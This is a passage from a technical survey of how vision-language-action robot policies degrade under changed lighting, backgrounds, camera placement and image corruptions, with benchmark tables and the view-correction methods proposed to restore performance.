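Cowling recommends locking the exposure at its training setting when testing how well a policy itself tolerates dim images. Whether to lock it in everyday use is less clear. In *LEGS*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three VLA policies for a humanoid robot on rendered images whose colours matched a camera with fixed exposure and white balance. On the real robot, the policies succeeded in 23 of 60 trials with those settings fixed and 18 of 60 with them on automatic, a difference that could easily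 be chance (p = 0.41). The team warns that fixed settings leave a policy sensitive to new lighting, though it did not measure by how much.

### Where automatic exposure stops helping

Watanabe and colleagues also tested their spotlight with a real SO-101 arm, leaving automatic exposure and white balance switched on. The arm had to put a red ball in a black bin, and they ran 40 trials per condition. Under the spotlight, SmolVLA's success rate fell from 67.5% to zero and π0.5's from 77.5% to 25.0%. Automatic exposure adjusts the whole image together, so it can't correct for a bright coloured pool of light on part of the table.

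Colour and contrast also mattered in other real-robot tests. *ThinkingVLA* (2026) tested policies under blue, red, pink, green and warm white lamps, with 25 trials per task. The performance of all the policies dropped notably on the two tasks where the robot had to pick out particular blocks by their appearance. *RoboAug* (2026) covered 20 unfamiliar lighting conditions on two robots, and the baseline policy performed worst under large shifts in colour temperature, strong shadows and moving, high-contrast light.

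Low light alone can still reduce performance. In *Event-VLA* (2026), π0 fell from 75.0% to 55.0% and OpenVLA-OFT from 70.0% to 57.5% over four real tasks with ten trials each. These losses are larger than Cowling's pooled change, but both studies ran only 40 trials per condition, so the results are compatible. The cameras in *Event-VLA* may also have been less able to compensate for the low light.

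Lighting with the same lux reading can produce different camera images. A lux reading measures light at one point, weighted by the sensitivity of the human eye, and doesn't capture the light's colour or direction, or the camera's response. In Cowling's experiment, the normal lighting matched the demonstrations in lux, but the front camera's images were 47% more saturated than in the training recordings. The low-light images were closer to the training colours.

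Tests that simulate darkness can err in the opposite direction. In a test described in *M-WAM* (2026), policies lost between 6 and 12 points when the researchers multiplied image brightness by 0.3. If they scaled ordinary gamma-compressed pixels, this left about $0.3^{2.2} \approx 7\%$ of the linear light, a 14-fold reduction. A real camera would correct much of that, so the test probably exaggerates the effect of uniform dimming. It also leaves out the noise and motion blur that come with the correction. Comparing the policy's actual input images with its training images, as Cowling suggests, avoids both problems.

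### Relighting recorded demonstrations

Recording every task under every kind of light would take far too long. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Physically-Based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation*, instead changed the light in demonstrations they already had. Their method starts with inverse rendering: from the first frame of a recording, a network estimates each surface's colour, roughness, metallic shine, orientation and distance. A renderer then computes how the scene would look under different light:

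$$I_0^* = \int_{\Omega} \mathcal{M}(\omega)\,\lambda(\omega)\,(\omega\cdot N)\,d\omega$$

Here $\lambda(\omega)$ is the light arriving from direction $\omega$, $\mathcal{M}$ describes how the material reflects it, and $N$ is the direction the surface faces. The last factor weakens light that strikes at a shallow angle, and the integral adds up the light from all directions above the surface. A video model then applies the new lighting to the remaining frames, while the recorded movements stay the same. After ten minutes' work on the first frame, each relit version of an episode takes about 20 seconds to produce.

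The team tested the method on a policy with a small image network and one fixed camera, not on a VLA. The robot had to put a plastic pear on a plate and fit a square nut onto a peg. One version of the policy learned from 200 demonstrations in white light. A second version also learned from 60 episodes made by relighting ten of those demonstrations with six kinds of light. The table shows the percentage of completed tasks, with 20 real trials per cell.

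| Light | Pear, original data | Pear, with relit data | Nut, original data | Nut, with relit data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, as in training | 60 | not tested | 85 | not tested |
| Dim | 50 | 40 | 55 | 80 |
| From the side, strong shadows | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Blue highlight on part of the scene | 0 | 20 | 0 | 45 |
| Red | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Green | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Blue | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Dim light did much less damage than shadows or colour. The paper reports an average gain of 38.75 points from relit data, but that figure combines completed tasks with trials in which the arm only reached the object. Under the six new lights, the arm reached the object in about 85% of trials, up from 19%, but completed the task in only 20%, up from 9%. Without relit data, the arm often went straight to the plate or peg without touching the object. After relit data was added, it often stopped just above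 the object with its gripper open.

The relit episodes also imitated the same six lights used in the test, so the gains don't show how the policy would perform under other lights. The team estimated the incoming light on a grid of only 32 by 16 pixels, which softened the shadows and missed strong reflections from the coloured lamps. A policy tested on such relit videos might therefore succeed under a simulated side lamp but fail under the real one.

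RoboLight's recordings can be relit more simply. Light adds up in raw images, so Jin and colleagues blended recordings of the same movement under different lamps, turning 2,800 real episodes into 196,000 synthetic ones. The results are physically accurate mixtures of the recorded lights, but this method can't simulate a lamp in a position that wasn't recorded.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) warn in *RoHIL* that fine-tuning a policy only on relit images can make it forget its original lighting. They relit recordings from one robot workstation to prepare a small reinforcement-learning policy for others, and kept original images in the training mix to prevent this forgetting. Half of each batch balanced original and relit images, and within that half, 75% original images worked best.

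### When the background matters

A new wall colour doesn't change the objects or the required movement, so an ideal policy would ignore it. Real policies tolerate some background changes but fail badly under others. *VLA-Trace* (2026) tests several VLA policies with the background hidden. One policy succeeded in 95.0% of runs when a coarse mosaic covered the background but in only 47.4% when the background was black. With the black background, its success rate ranged from 2% to 100% across ten tasks. The policy probably didn't need fine background detail, since the mosaic hid that too. The black area may have disrupted the policy because it looked unlike anything in training.

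Backgrounds do more harm when the training data links them to particular movements. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a real robot that had to pull a book from a shelf. It was supposed to pull horizontally unless another book lay on top, in which case it had to pull vertically to keep the upper book from falling. Both movements were equally common in the demonstrations, but the horizontal one appeared more often against a white background. Against white, the policy often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, and succeeded in 44% of trials. Success rose to 84% after the researchers found the misleading demonstrations and rebalanced the data.

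The background also determines how well an object stands out. *SEVO* (2026) uses transparent water bottles as targets because they blend into most surroundings. Its policy, trained mostly above dark floors, had trouble in a laboratory with a white floor. A new policy trained on 80 episodes from that laboratory could grasp the bottles there.

A pale floor or tablecloth reflects more light, so automatic exposure may shorten the exposure and make the objects on it look darker, even if the lighting hasn't changed. A dark cloth can have the opposite effect and bring a white cup closer to clipping. A simulator test that changes only the table's texture does not capture these exposure changes.

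Changing the target object usually lowers a policy's success rate more than changing the background. In humanoid experiments, Kim and colleagues replaced a wooden table with a blue one. Policies trained on 200 episodes with the original table did at least as well as policies trained on 50 episodes that included the blue one. When the team also replaced the orange and plate with an apple and a box, and changed the instruction to match, the first group succeeded in only 10% of trials on each of three tasks. The second group, which had trained on examples of the new objects and instruction, succeeded in 50%, 40% and 30% of trials.

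## Moved cameras and changed viewpoints

Bumping a camera stand changes the image but not where the objects are or how the arm should move. Many policies fail anyway, because they learned from a fixed camera to map pixels directly to arm positions, and that mapping is wrong once the camera moves.

### What a 5° turn does to the picture

Suppose a scene camera stands 1 m from the table and a cleaner turns it by 5°. The centre of the image now shows a point about 9 cm (1 m × tan 5°) from the old one. In a 224-pixel image with a 45° field of view, the angle LIBERO's scene camera covers, objects near the centre shift by about 24 pixels. OpenVLA's patches are 14 pixels wide, so a cup appears one or two patches from where it was in the demonstrations. A policy that relies on the shortcut would reach about 9 cm to one side of the cup.

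Sliding the camera sideways is harder to undo. A turn shifts near and far objects by almost the same amount, whereas a slide of length $t$ shifts an object at distance $Z$ by

$$\Delta u \approx \frac{f\,t}{Z}$$

pixels, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels (about 270 here). After a 5 cm slide, an object 1 m away shifts by 14 pixels and one 50 cm away by 27. The gripper therefore shifts against the background, and some surfaces come into view while others disappear. Stretching or shifting the flat image can't reverse this. An exact correction needs the distance to every visible point, plus some way to fill in whatever the moved camera can't see.

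### Robust to noise but not to a moved camera

*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) presents w²VLA, a policy in which the link between pixels and movement is unusually easy to see. The policy splits each instruction into an object and a skill. A heatmap marks where the object is on the grid of image patches, and the network learns which hand movement goes with each place on that grid.

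On LIBERO-Plus, w²VLA lost 0.5 points under image noise, 1.1 under new backgrounds and 1.6 under new lighting. When the camera moved, it lost 78.8 points, falling from 88.6% to 9.8%. π0.5 lost more than w²VLA under noise (10 points) but far less under camera changes (25 points). A good score on one kind of visual change is therefore poor evidence of how a model will handle another.

The noise result somewhat overstates how well the policy handles noise, because the heatmaps in this experiment came from the simulator's exact object outlines, which image noise can't corrupt. Those outlines should also have marked the right object after the camera moved, which makes the camera result more informative. The policy could locate the object in the image and still send the hand to the wrong place. Tsagkas and colleagues suggest converting the heatmap into 3D positions relative to the robot's base,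 which would stay the same when the camera moves.

### Camera results by model

The camera variants in LIBERO-Plus change only the scene camera. Fei and colleagues moved it back to as much as twice its original distance, swung it around the scene by 15° to 75°, or turned it in place by 2° to 10°. The table gives success rates in percent. For the last column, Lyu and colleagues reran the tests without the stray file-name text in the instructions.

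| Policy | Standard LIBERO | Camera variants, as published | Camera variants, clean instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.1 | not run |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 1.8 | not run |
| Nora | 87.9 | 2.2 | not run |
| OpenVLA-OFT, scene camera only | 95.3 | 10.4 | not run |
| π0 | 94.2 | 13.8 | 68.0 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 55.2 | not run |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 56.4 | 62.5 |
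| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 65.1 | not run |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 72.0 | 76.5 |

OpenVLA-OFT does much better with a wrist camera, whose view of the object stays familiar when the scene camera moves. It also does worse on longer tasks. With clean instructions, it succeeded on 91.8% of camera variants in the Spatial suite but only 35.3% in the Long suite.

Moving the wrist camera can reduce success more than moving the scene camera. In *AnyCamVLA*, Heo, Woo and colleagues (2026) shifted one camera at a time on LIBERO-Long, where π0.5 normally succeeds in 92.4% of runs. Its average success rate fell to 49.0% when they moved the scene camera and to 28.6% when they moved the wrist camera. They report that shifting the wrist camera by 3 cm can halve the success rate.

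Real robots show a similar decline. In *CoRe-VLA*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) moved the scene camera of a UR7e arm while keeping it pointed at the middle of the table. In 30 trials at each distance, spread over five tasks, π0.5's success rate fell from 96.7% at the training position to 66.7% after a shift of 0.4 m, 50.0% after 0.8 m and 13.3% after 1.6 m.

The arm usually moved competently in those failed trials. At 1.6 m, 77% of all π0.5 trials ended with a competent movement at the wrong stage of the task or on the wrong object. In one task the robot had to open a basket's lid before picking up a tape measure, but it grasped the tape measure while the lid was still closed. Pan and colleagues think the policy falls back on the wrist view, which shows something to grasp but not the state of the whole table. The behaviour fits that explanation, but they did not test it by blocking the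 wrist camera.

### Right direction, wrong distance

Lyu and colleagues found that when the camera was moved, the first movement a policy planned was off by only 1° to 4° in direction but by 17% to 28% in length. If the hand should travel 20 cm, a 4° error would put it 1.4 cm off to the side, while the length error would make it miss by 3.4 to 5.6 cm.

The next test measured how much of the lost performance better images could restore. The policies' weights and the wrist image stayed the same, while the scene image was replaced with different versions. The table shows success rates in percent on the camera variants of the Goal and Long suites (408 and 419 variants). The first row comes from separate runs with the camera in its training position.

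| Scene image | π0, Goal / Long | π0.5, Goal / Long | OpenVLA-OFT, Goal / Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training camera | 95.0 / 84.0 | 96.0 / 91.0 | 98.0 / 91.0 |
| Moved camera, uncorrected | 65.2 / 44.9 | 84.3 / 52.7 | 79.7 / 35.3 |
| Flat warp with the true camera positions | 60.8 / 41.5 | 74.8 / 51.3 | 70.8 / 38.7 |
| 3D redrawing with the simulator's geometry | 89.7 / 74.7 | 88.7 / 77.8 | 90.4 / 76.1 |
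| 3D redrawing with estimated geometry | 82.6 / 62.5 | 76.0 / 60.4 | 72.8 / 51.3 |
| HOMEWARD | 93.4 / 78.3 | 94.4 / 94.0 | 91.4 / 72.3 |

Redrawing the scene in 3D with the simulator's exact depth and camera positions recovered much of the loss and cut the error in movement length to between 3% and 10%. So most of the failure comes from the unfamiliar view. The flat warp treats everything as if it lay on one plane, which misplaces anything above the table, including the arm. On the Goal suite, the flat warp did worse than no correction for all three policies.

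Real robots have no simulator to supply the geometry, so Lyu and colleagues estimated it with VGGT, a neural network that infers camera positions and depth from ordinary images. On Goal, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 performed worse with this correction than with the uncorrected view. VGGT placed the table and objects fairly well but reconstructed the thin, shiny, moving arm as separate pieces at different depths.

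### How HOMEWARD redraws the training view

The robot's joint readings already give the shape and position of its arm, so HOMEWARD, a method by Lyu and colleagues, estimates the scene from images and draws the arm from the joint readings. Before deployment, it needs one picture of the workspace from the training camera, a 3D model of the robot, and the training camera's measured position relative to the robot's base. Nobody has to measure the new camera's position.

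1. At the start of a task, VGGT compares the stored picture with the first image from the moved camera. It estimates both camera positions and lenses, and HOMEWARD keeps these estimates for the rest of the task.
2. For each later image, VGGT estimates only depth. HOMEWARD rescales the result so that parts of the scene that haven't changed keep the depth they had at the start.
3. Each pixel $u$ moves to its place in the training view:

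$$p = D_t(u)\,K_t^{-1}\tilde{u}, \qquad X = E_t^{-1}p, \qquad u^{\star} = \Pi(K_{\text{ref}}\,E_{\text{ref}}\,X)$$

Here $\tilde{u}$ is the pixel in homogeneous coordinates, and $K_t^{-1}$ uses the lens data to convert it to a viewing direction. The depth $D_t(u)$ gives the position of the point $p$ along that direction. $E_t^{-1}$ converts $p$ from the moved camera's coordinates to shared coordinates, giving $X$, and $E_{\text{ref}}$ converts $X$ to the training camera's coordinates. $K_{\text{ref}}$ and the projection $\Pi$ then give the point's position $u^{\star}$ in the training image.

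4. HOMEWARD drops pixels at sharp depth edges, where the estimates are least reliable, and fills the gaps from the stored picture. On average, 70% of the redrawn scene comes from the live image.
5. A renderer draws the arm as the training camera would see it and lays it over the scene:

$$\hat{I}_t = M_t \odot R_t + (1-M_t)\odot S_t$$

Here $S_t$ is the redrawn scene, $R_t$ is the drawn arm, and $M_t$ is a mask that is 1 where the arm covers the scene and 0 elsewhere. $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication.

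The renderer draws only the moving parts of the robot. When Lyu and colleagues also drew the pedestal, which the tabletop normally hides, it covered part of the workspace and OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on Goal fell to 39.0%. HOMEWARD can beat redrawing with perfect geometry because its renderer draws the arm. Even with exact depth, the moved camera can't see surfaces behind the arm or on its far side, so the redrawn arm has gaps.

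### Results on all 1,599 camera variants

Lyu and colleagues compared HOMEWARD with Heo and colleagues' AnyCamVLA, which uses a trained image network to produce the view from the training camera. They ran AnyCamVLA with the moved camera's true position and again with VGGT's estimate of it. They also tried a crude control, a still picture of the workspace from the training camera with the arm drawn on top in its current pose.

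| Scene image | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | π0 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.5 | 76.5 | 68.0 | 3.6 |
| Still picture with current arm | 52.8 | 82.7 | 87.0 | 8.2 |
| AnyCamVLA, estimated position | 79.5 | 82.1 | 83.1 | 14.1 |
| AnyCamVLA, true position | 80.7 | 85.1 | 87.5 | 26.0 |
| HOMEWARD | 77.6 | 95.1 | 91.2 | 26.4 |
| Simulator geometry with drawn arm | 90.2 | 96.4 | 92.4 | 49.7 |

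HOMEWARD raised success by 15 to 23 points for all four policies. It clearly outperformed AnyCamVLA with true positions on π0.5, by 9.9 points (95% interval 3.5 to 16.8), and had a small lead on π0. The two methods did not differ significantly on the other two policies.

The still picture came from a different starting state and never changed, so it couldn't show where the objects were during the run. Yet it raised π0's score by 19 points, compared with 23 for HOMEWARD. The wrist camera stayed live, and objects in LIBERO start in much the same places each time, so a familiar background and arm were apparently enough for many tasks. This makes LIBERO a weak test, at least for π0, of whether a corrected view puts the objects in the right place.

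HOMEWARD has clear weaknesses. In 53 variants of the Object suite where the camera had only moved straight back, VGGT's estimate of the camera's position was off by more than 20 cm, and π0.5's success rate fell from 100% to 67.9%. In a separate test on LIBERO-Long, which moved the camera along wide arcs around the workspace, HOMEWARD raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 33.7% to 61.7%, but AnyCamVLA reached 76.9% with the true camera positions. VGGT's typical position error grew from 2 cm on the smallest arcs to 7 cm on the largest. When the position estimate is off, a warped copy of the real arm can also appear beside the drawn one.

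Correcting the view takes time and graphics memory. On an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics card, HOMEWARD uses 6.6 GiB and adds about 0.21 seconds to each prediction, or 27 milliseconds per action when the robot executes eight actions between predictions. When given the camera position, AnyCamVLA uses 1.1 GiB and takes about 32 milliseconds per prediction. The simulator stops time during this computation, which isn't possible with a real arm. Making the simulated robot hold still for a quarter of a second at each prediction changed its success rate by less than four percentage points, but feeding it images a quarter of a second old without pausing ruined performance.

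Small errors of 10 mm and 1° in the training camera's recorded position lowered performance by at most 3.2 points. If the camera hasn't moved, a check at the start normally lets the original images through unchanged. Lyu and colleagues have not tested HOMEWARD on a physical robot, where the drawn arm will differ in colour from the real one and a hand or object may block the view of the gripper.

### Other ways to redraw the view

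GS-VLA (Park and Kim, 2026), CoRe-VLA (Pan and colleagues) and the method in *VistaBot* (2026) also correct the image before passing it to the policy. They differ mainly in what an engineer has to know or train beforehand.

| Method | Data needed about the moved camera | What needs training | Tested on a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOMEWARD | None | Nothing | No |
| AnyCamVLA | Position, angle and lens | Image network, for simulated scenes | Yes |
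| GS-VLA | Position, angle, lens and depth | Small image network | No |
| VistaBot | Lens | 3D model and parts of the policy | Yes |
| CoRe-VLA | Position, angle, lens and depth | Small image-restoration network | Yes |

AnyCamVLA uses a network with 171 million parameters that takes the current images and camera data and directly outputs the images the training cameras would have taken, without building an explicit 3D model. It can also correct for a moved wrist camera, and raised π0.5's success rate from 28.6% to 88.6% in Heo and colleagues' wrist-camera test. But the network has to suit the scenes where it is used. The original version, trained on videos of real interiors, reduced π0.5's success on LIBERO-Long from 49.0% to 33.2%. Heo and colleagues fixed this by training the network further on images of 491 simulated scenes, without any robot actions. On a real Franka arm, the original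 version kept success close to the level at the training view in four tasks with ten trials each.

GS-VLA is far smaller, with 4 million parameters. It turns every pixel into a soft coloured blob in 3D, called a Gaussian, and places it using measured depth. The network adjusts each blob's position, shape, colour and opacity, and a renderer then draws the blobs from the camera's training position. For camera shifts on the scale of a metre, this raised π0.5's success rate on the Spatial suite from 42.6% to 86.8%, while moving the pixels by depth alone reached 56.5%. When Park and Kim tried a network almost four times larger, its images were closer to the true training view but the policy did slightly worse, so better images don't reliably make the policy more successful.

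GS-VLA's main practical problem is getting accurate depth. When Park and Kim replaced the simulator's exact depth with estimates from a general-purpose network, success fell to 44.5%, barely better than with no correction. Training the depth network on LIBERO images brought success back up to 71.7%. Errors in the recorded camera position mattered most on long tasks. An error of 5 cm and 5° cut success on LIBERO-Long from 65.4% to 41.6%.

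CoRe-VLA gets its depth from a calibrated depth camera and moves the pixels with the same kind of geometry as HOMEWARD. A second network then repairs the blur, colour shifts and lost texture that this causes. Pan and colleagues trained this network to restore frames from existing demonstration videos that they had damaged in similar ways. Even when the camera hadn't moved, redrawing the image without repair cut π0.5's success on the real robot from 96.7% to 83.3%, and the repair network raised it to 93.3%.

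After a 1.6 m camera shift, CoRe-VLA raised real-robot success from 13.3% to 83.3% for π0.5, from 6.7% to 80.0% for GR00T, and from 6.7% to 60.0% for OpenVLA-OFT. With 30 trials per condition, the exact rates are uncertain, but chance can't plausibly explain gains this large. CoRe-VLA's correction nearly doubled the time per prediction, from 244 to 478 milliseconds. Pan and colleagues offset much of the delay by letting the arm continue its current movement while the computer prepared the next one.

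The real-robot tests of VistaBot used views 45° to either side of the training camera. ACT, the small policy from the Colosseum V2 tests, averaged 79% from the training view and 15% and 18% from the two side views. VistaBot raised the side-view averages to 53% and 61%. Without correction, π0 also fell, from 87% to 22% and 28%, so its larger scale and broader training gave it little protection.

### Training on more views

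Engineers can instead train the policy on more viewpoints. This is easy in simulation, where a renderer can show each demonstration from as many camera positions as needed. Heo and colleagues retrained π0.5 on LIBERO demonstrations with 50 sampled scene-camera positions. Average success under moved cameras rose from 69.9% to 87.2%, compared with 94.5% for AnyCamVLA. But success from the original camera position fell as this training continued, and retraining on new views of just one task made the policy worse at the other nine when the camera moved.

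Real demonstrations usually come from one or two fixed cameras, so *View-Invariant Policy Learning via Zero-Shot Novel View Synthesis* (2024) adds views using image generators that can create a new view from a single picture. This suits existing robot data, because most datasets in Open X-Embodiment, a large shared collection, don't record camera positions. *Learning to Act Robustly with View-Invariant Latent Actions* (2026) makes a compact code that describes how the robot and objects move stable across views, rather than the features of the whole image.

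View correction can further improve a retrained policy, mainly on viewpoints that its training didn't cover. Lyu and colleagues added HOMEWARD to the OpenVLA-OFT version that Fei and colleagues had retrained on altered scenes. On long tasks with the camera swung around the workspace, the correction raised success by 15.1 points, to 83.3%. On LIBERO-Plus camera variants, which resemble the policy's training data, it lowered success by 4.7 points, to 91.1%.

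Adapting a policy with one new demonstration recorded after the camera moves takes less work than full retraining. *VLA-ZO* (Kim, Kim and Gong, 2026) adapted π0.5's action head this way and raised its average success under moved cameras from 48.3% to 63.6%.

### Telling the policy where its camera is

A policy can also receive the camera's position as an input. Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, encode it separately for every pixel, as the line in space along which that pixel looks. If the camera is at $o$ and the pixel looks in direction $d$, its Plücker coordinates are

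$$(d,\; o \times d)$$

These six numbers identify the line completely. When the camera moves, a cup at the left edge of the image comes with different numbers, so the policy can learn to connect arm movements with lines in space rather than with fixed pixels. Adding the numbers improved performance across viewpoints for ACT, Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, without depth measurements.

Jiang and colleagues also found that policies that aren't given the camera's position often infer it from the fixed background, where a table edge or a wall socket can serve as a landmark. Training with many camera positions in one room may therefore look successful even though the policy has learned to depend on that room. To detect this dependence, they built six simulated tasks in versions with fixed and randomized scenes. Policies that relied on the background failed when the workspace or the camera placement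 changed, while policies that received the camera's position kept working. However, that position has to be accurate. If someone bumps the camera and nobody measures its position again, the policy receives the new image with the old coordinates.

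## Noise, blur, dirt, occlusion and compression

A well-placed camera in good light can still produce a degraded image. Sensors add noise, movement blurs edges, grease blurs part of the frame, and compression discards detail. Researchers call these faults image corruptions, and most experiments simulate them by applying a short procedure to a clean image.

### The main corruptions

In the table, $x$ is the clean image, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and $x'$ is the corrupted one. Each pixel gets its own random number $n$, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The expression $k * x$ replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, using the weights in $k$.

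| Corruption | Procedure | Physical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | $x' = x + n$ | Sensor electronics, especially at high gain |
| Speckle noise | $x' = x + x\,n$ | Fluctuations that grow with brightness |
| Salt-and-pepper (impulse) noise | Random pixels turn black or white, with new ones in each frame | Readout or transmission errors |
| Dead pixels | The same pixels always keep one value | Sensor defects |
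| Motion blur | $x' = k * x$, where $k$ is a line | Movement during the exposure |
| Defocus blur | $x' = k * x$, where $k$ is a disc | A lens focused at the wrong distance |
| Zoom blur | Average of the image and enlarged copies | The camera moves towards the scene during the exposure |
| Fog | $x' = (1-\alpha)x + \alpha A$ | Mist scatters light of brightness $A$ into the lens |
| Blocked region or lens dirt | $x' = (1-m)x + m\,c$ | Something of brightness $c$ and opacity $m$ covers part of the view |
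| JPEG compression | The encoder splits the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds off their fine detail | Limited storage or bandwidth |

Each procedure has a strength setting, and the scales differ between papers. ImageNet-C, a widely used set of corruptions for testing image recognition, has five levels. Its Gaussian noise rises from $\sigma = 0.08$ at level 1 to 0.38 at level 5. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from 0 to 1 on which the strongest noise has $\sigma = 25/255$, or about 0.10. This maximum is only slightly above ImageNet-C's weakest level. Image size also affects the strength. If a program adds noise before shrinking the image for the policy, the shrinking removes some of the noise by averaging neighbouring pixels.

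### Noise in LIBERO-Plus

Fei and colleagues built the noise category in LIBERO-Plus from motion blur, zoom blur, fog, Gaussian blur (similar to defocus) and glass blur (which displaces nearby pixels as textured glass would). The category contains no pixel noise and mostly tests how well a policy copes with lost detail. The table gives success rates in percent from the first study.

| Policy | Unchanged | Image noise |
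|---|---|---|
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 12.2 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 17.6 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 19.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 25.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, scene camera only | 95.3 | 51.4 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 73.8 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all suites together | 97.6 | 76.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 76.7 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 79.4 |

Noise reduces success more on longer tasks. On the finished benchmark, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on 96.3% of noise variants in the Spatial suite and 63.5% in the Long suite.

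The benchmark appears to corrupt only the scene camera, which would leave policies with a wrist camera one clean view. This isn't certain, because Fei and colleagues say the noise goes into the "input images" and don't name a camera. But the results are consistent with it, since OpenVLA-OFT lost 20 points with its wrist camera and 44 without it.

In a more extreme test, Fei and colleagues replaced the scene image with a black frame and left the wrist image unchanged. Three policies still succeeded in 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3% of runs. With both images black, success fell almost to zero. A LIBERO-Plus noise score may therefore overestimate how well a policy handles faults that affect both cameras, such as steam, dust or an overloaded video link.

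Fei and colleagues also ran a small test on a real robot that picked up cookies. Success fell from 66.7% with normal images to 60%, 40% and 0% at three increasing noise levels. Every score under noise is a multiple of 20%, so each level may have had only five trials.

### Severe blur does more harm than JPEG compression

In *StableVLA*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separately applied up to 19 types of corruption from ImageNet-C to the four LIBERO suites at severity levels 3, 4 and 5, with 500 runs per suite for each type and level. The policies included VLA-Adapter, whose language model has only half a billion parameters. The table shows success rates at level 5, in percent, averaged over the four suites.

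| Corruption | OpenVLA | VLA-Adapter | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 96 | 96 | 97 |
| Motion blur | 0 | 13 | 19 | 18 |
| Defocus blur | 0 | 11 | 31 | 5 |
| Zoom blur | 0 | 29 | 44 | 62 |
| Gaussian noise | 0 | 15 | 40 | 31 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 0 | 17 | 41 | 36 |
| Speckle noise | 3 | 52 | 67 | 85 |
| Fog | 25 | 38 | 58 | 78 |
| Spatter on the lens | 6 | 48 | 82 | 95 |
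| JPEG compression | 28 | 90 | 91 | 95 |

π0.5 hardly reacts to heavy JPEG compression but almost always fails under heavy defocus. JPEG keeps the large shapes and most of the strong edges, whereas defocus spreads exactly the edges that show where an object ends. That probably explains much of the difference, although the levels of different corruptions aren't equally strong in any physical sense.

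Performance can also drop sharply over a narrow range of noise levels. π0.5 averaged 95% under Gaussian noise at level 3 ($\sigma = 0.18$), 85% at level 4 (0.26) and 31% at level 5 (0.38). *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate experiment that agrees with the level 3 result. With $\sigma = 0.20$, π0.5's success on LIBERO-Long fell only from 90% to 87%. Policies can differ widely in how much noise they tolerate, however, and the same noise cut SmolVLA's success from 43% to 13%.

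### How far the predicted joint angles move

Fang and colleagues used recordings from a real AgileX Piper arm to measure how a damaged image changes the movement itself, which success rates don't show. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 193 demonstrations, then gave it 256 camera frames from other recording sessions in three versions: clean, corrupted, and repaired by a small image-restoration network.

π0.5 starts each prediction from random numbers, so two predictions from the same clean image already differ, by an average of 0.65° per joint. This sampling spread is a useful yardstick. For the comparison itself, the team used the same random numbers for all three versions, so that only the images could change the result.

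The table shows how far π0.5's predicted movement is from its prediction for the clean image (the shift) and from the human demonstrator's movement (the error). Both are averages over the 50 predicted steps, in degrees per joint. In each cell, the first number is for the corrupted image and the second is for the repaired one.

| Corruption | Setting | Shift from clean prediction | Error against demonstration |
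|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 / 0.015 | 2.12 / 2.12 |
| Haze | Up to 42% opaque | 0.14 / 0.03 | 2.11 / 2.13 |
| JPEG | Quality 34 out of 100 | 0.32 / 0.27 | 2.21 / 2.22 |
| Rain | Strength 0.6 | 0.58 / 0.17 | 2.17 / 2.16 |
| Gaussian noise | $\sigma = 0.05$ | 0.63 / 0.23 | 2.10 / 2.20 |
| Snow | Strength 0.6 | 0.64 / 0.11 | 2.23 / 2.12 |
| Low light | 44% of brightness, plus noise | 0.77 / 0.29 | 2.14 / 2.21 |
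| Motion blur | Line about 32 pixels long | 1.36 / 0.56 | 2.56 / 2.28 |

Only motion blur moved the prediction well beyond the sampling spread. An error of 1.36° in the arm's base joint would make a hand 50 cm away miss by about 12 mm. Comparing a corruption's effect with the sampling spread can understate its harm, because random differences tend to cancel out over successive predictions, while a corruption could push the arm the same way every time.

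Repair brought every prediction closer to the clean one, but not always closer to the demonstration. Under Gaussian noise, repair raised the error against the demonstration from 2.10° to 2.20°. This is possible because the clean prediction is itself 2.12° away from the demonstration. A person and a policy can pick up the same cube along different paths, and a corrupted image can by chance shift the prediction towards the person's path. A difference of a tenth of a degree probably matters little for the task.

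Fang and colleagues then increased the strength of the image degradations. Even at the maximum setting, rain, snow, haze, noise and JPEG compression changed the error against the demonstration by at most 8%. Motion blur raised the error by 15% at strength 0.2 and by 134% at the maximum, and maximum low light raised it by 117%.

Trials on the arm confirmed that blur can make the policy fail. The task was to put a cube in a box or a cup on a coaster, and the images from both cameras had the same corruption. With clean images, π0.5 succeeded in all 40 trials. With motion blur at strength 0.6, it succeeded in 3 of 40, and the repair network raised this to 35 of 40. Without the repair network, the policy reached the objects but opened and closed its gripper 4 to 13 times per run without grasping them properly. At strength 0.8, the gripper never opened by more than 1 mm.

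Strength 0.6 is very heavy blur, though, smearing every point along a line of about 45 pixels in an image 168 pixels high. The 7 mm of hand movement in the long-exposure example covers only about 2 pixels in a 224-pixel image from a scene camera 1 m away with a 45° field of view. The same movement covers about 19 pixels for a wrist camera 10 cm from an object, so real motion blur is mainly a problem for the wrist view.

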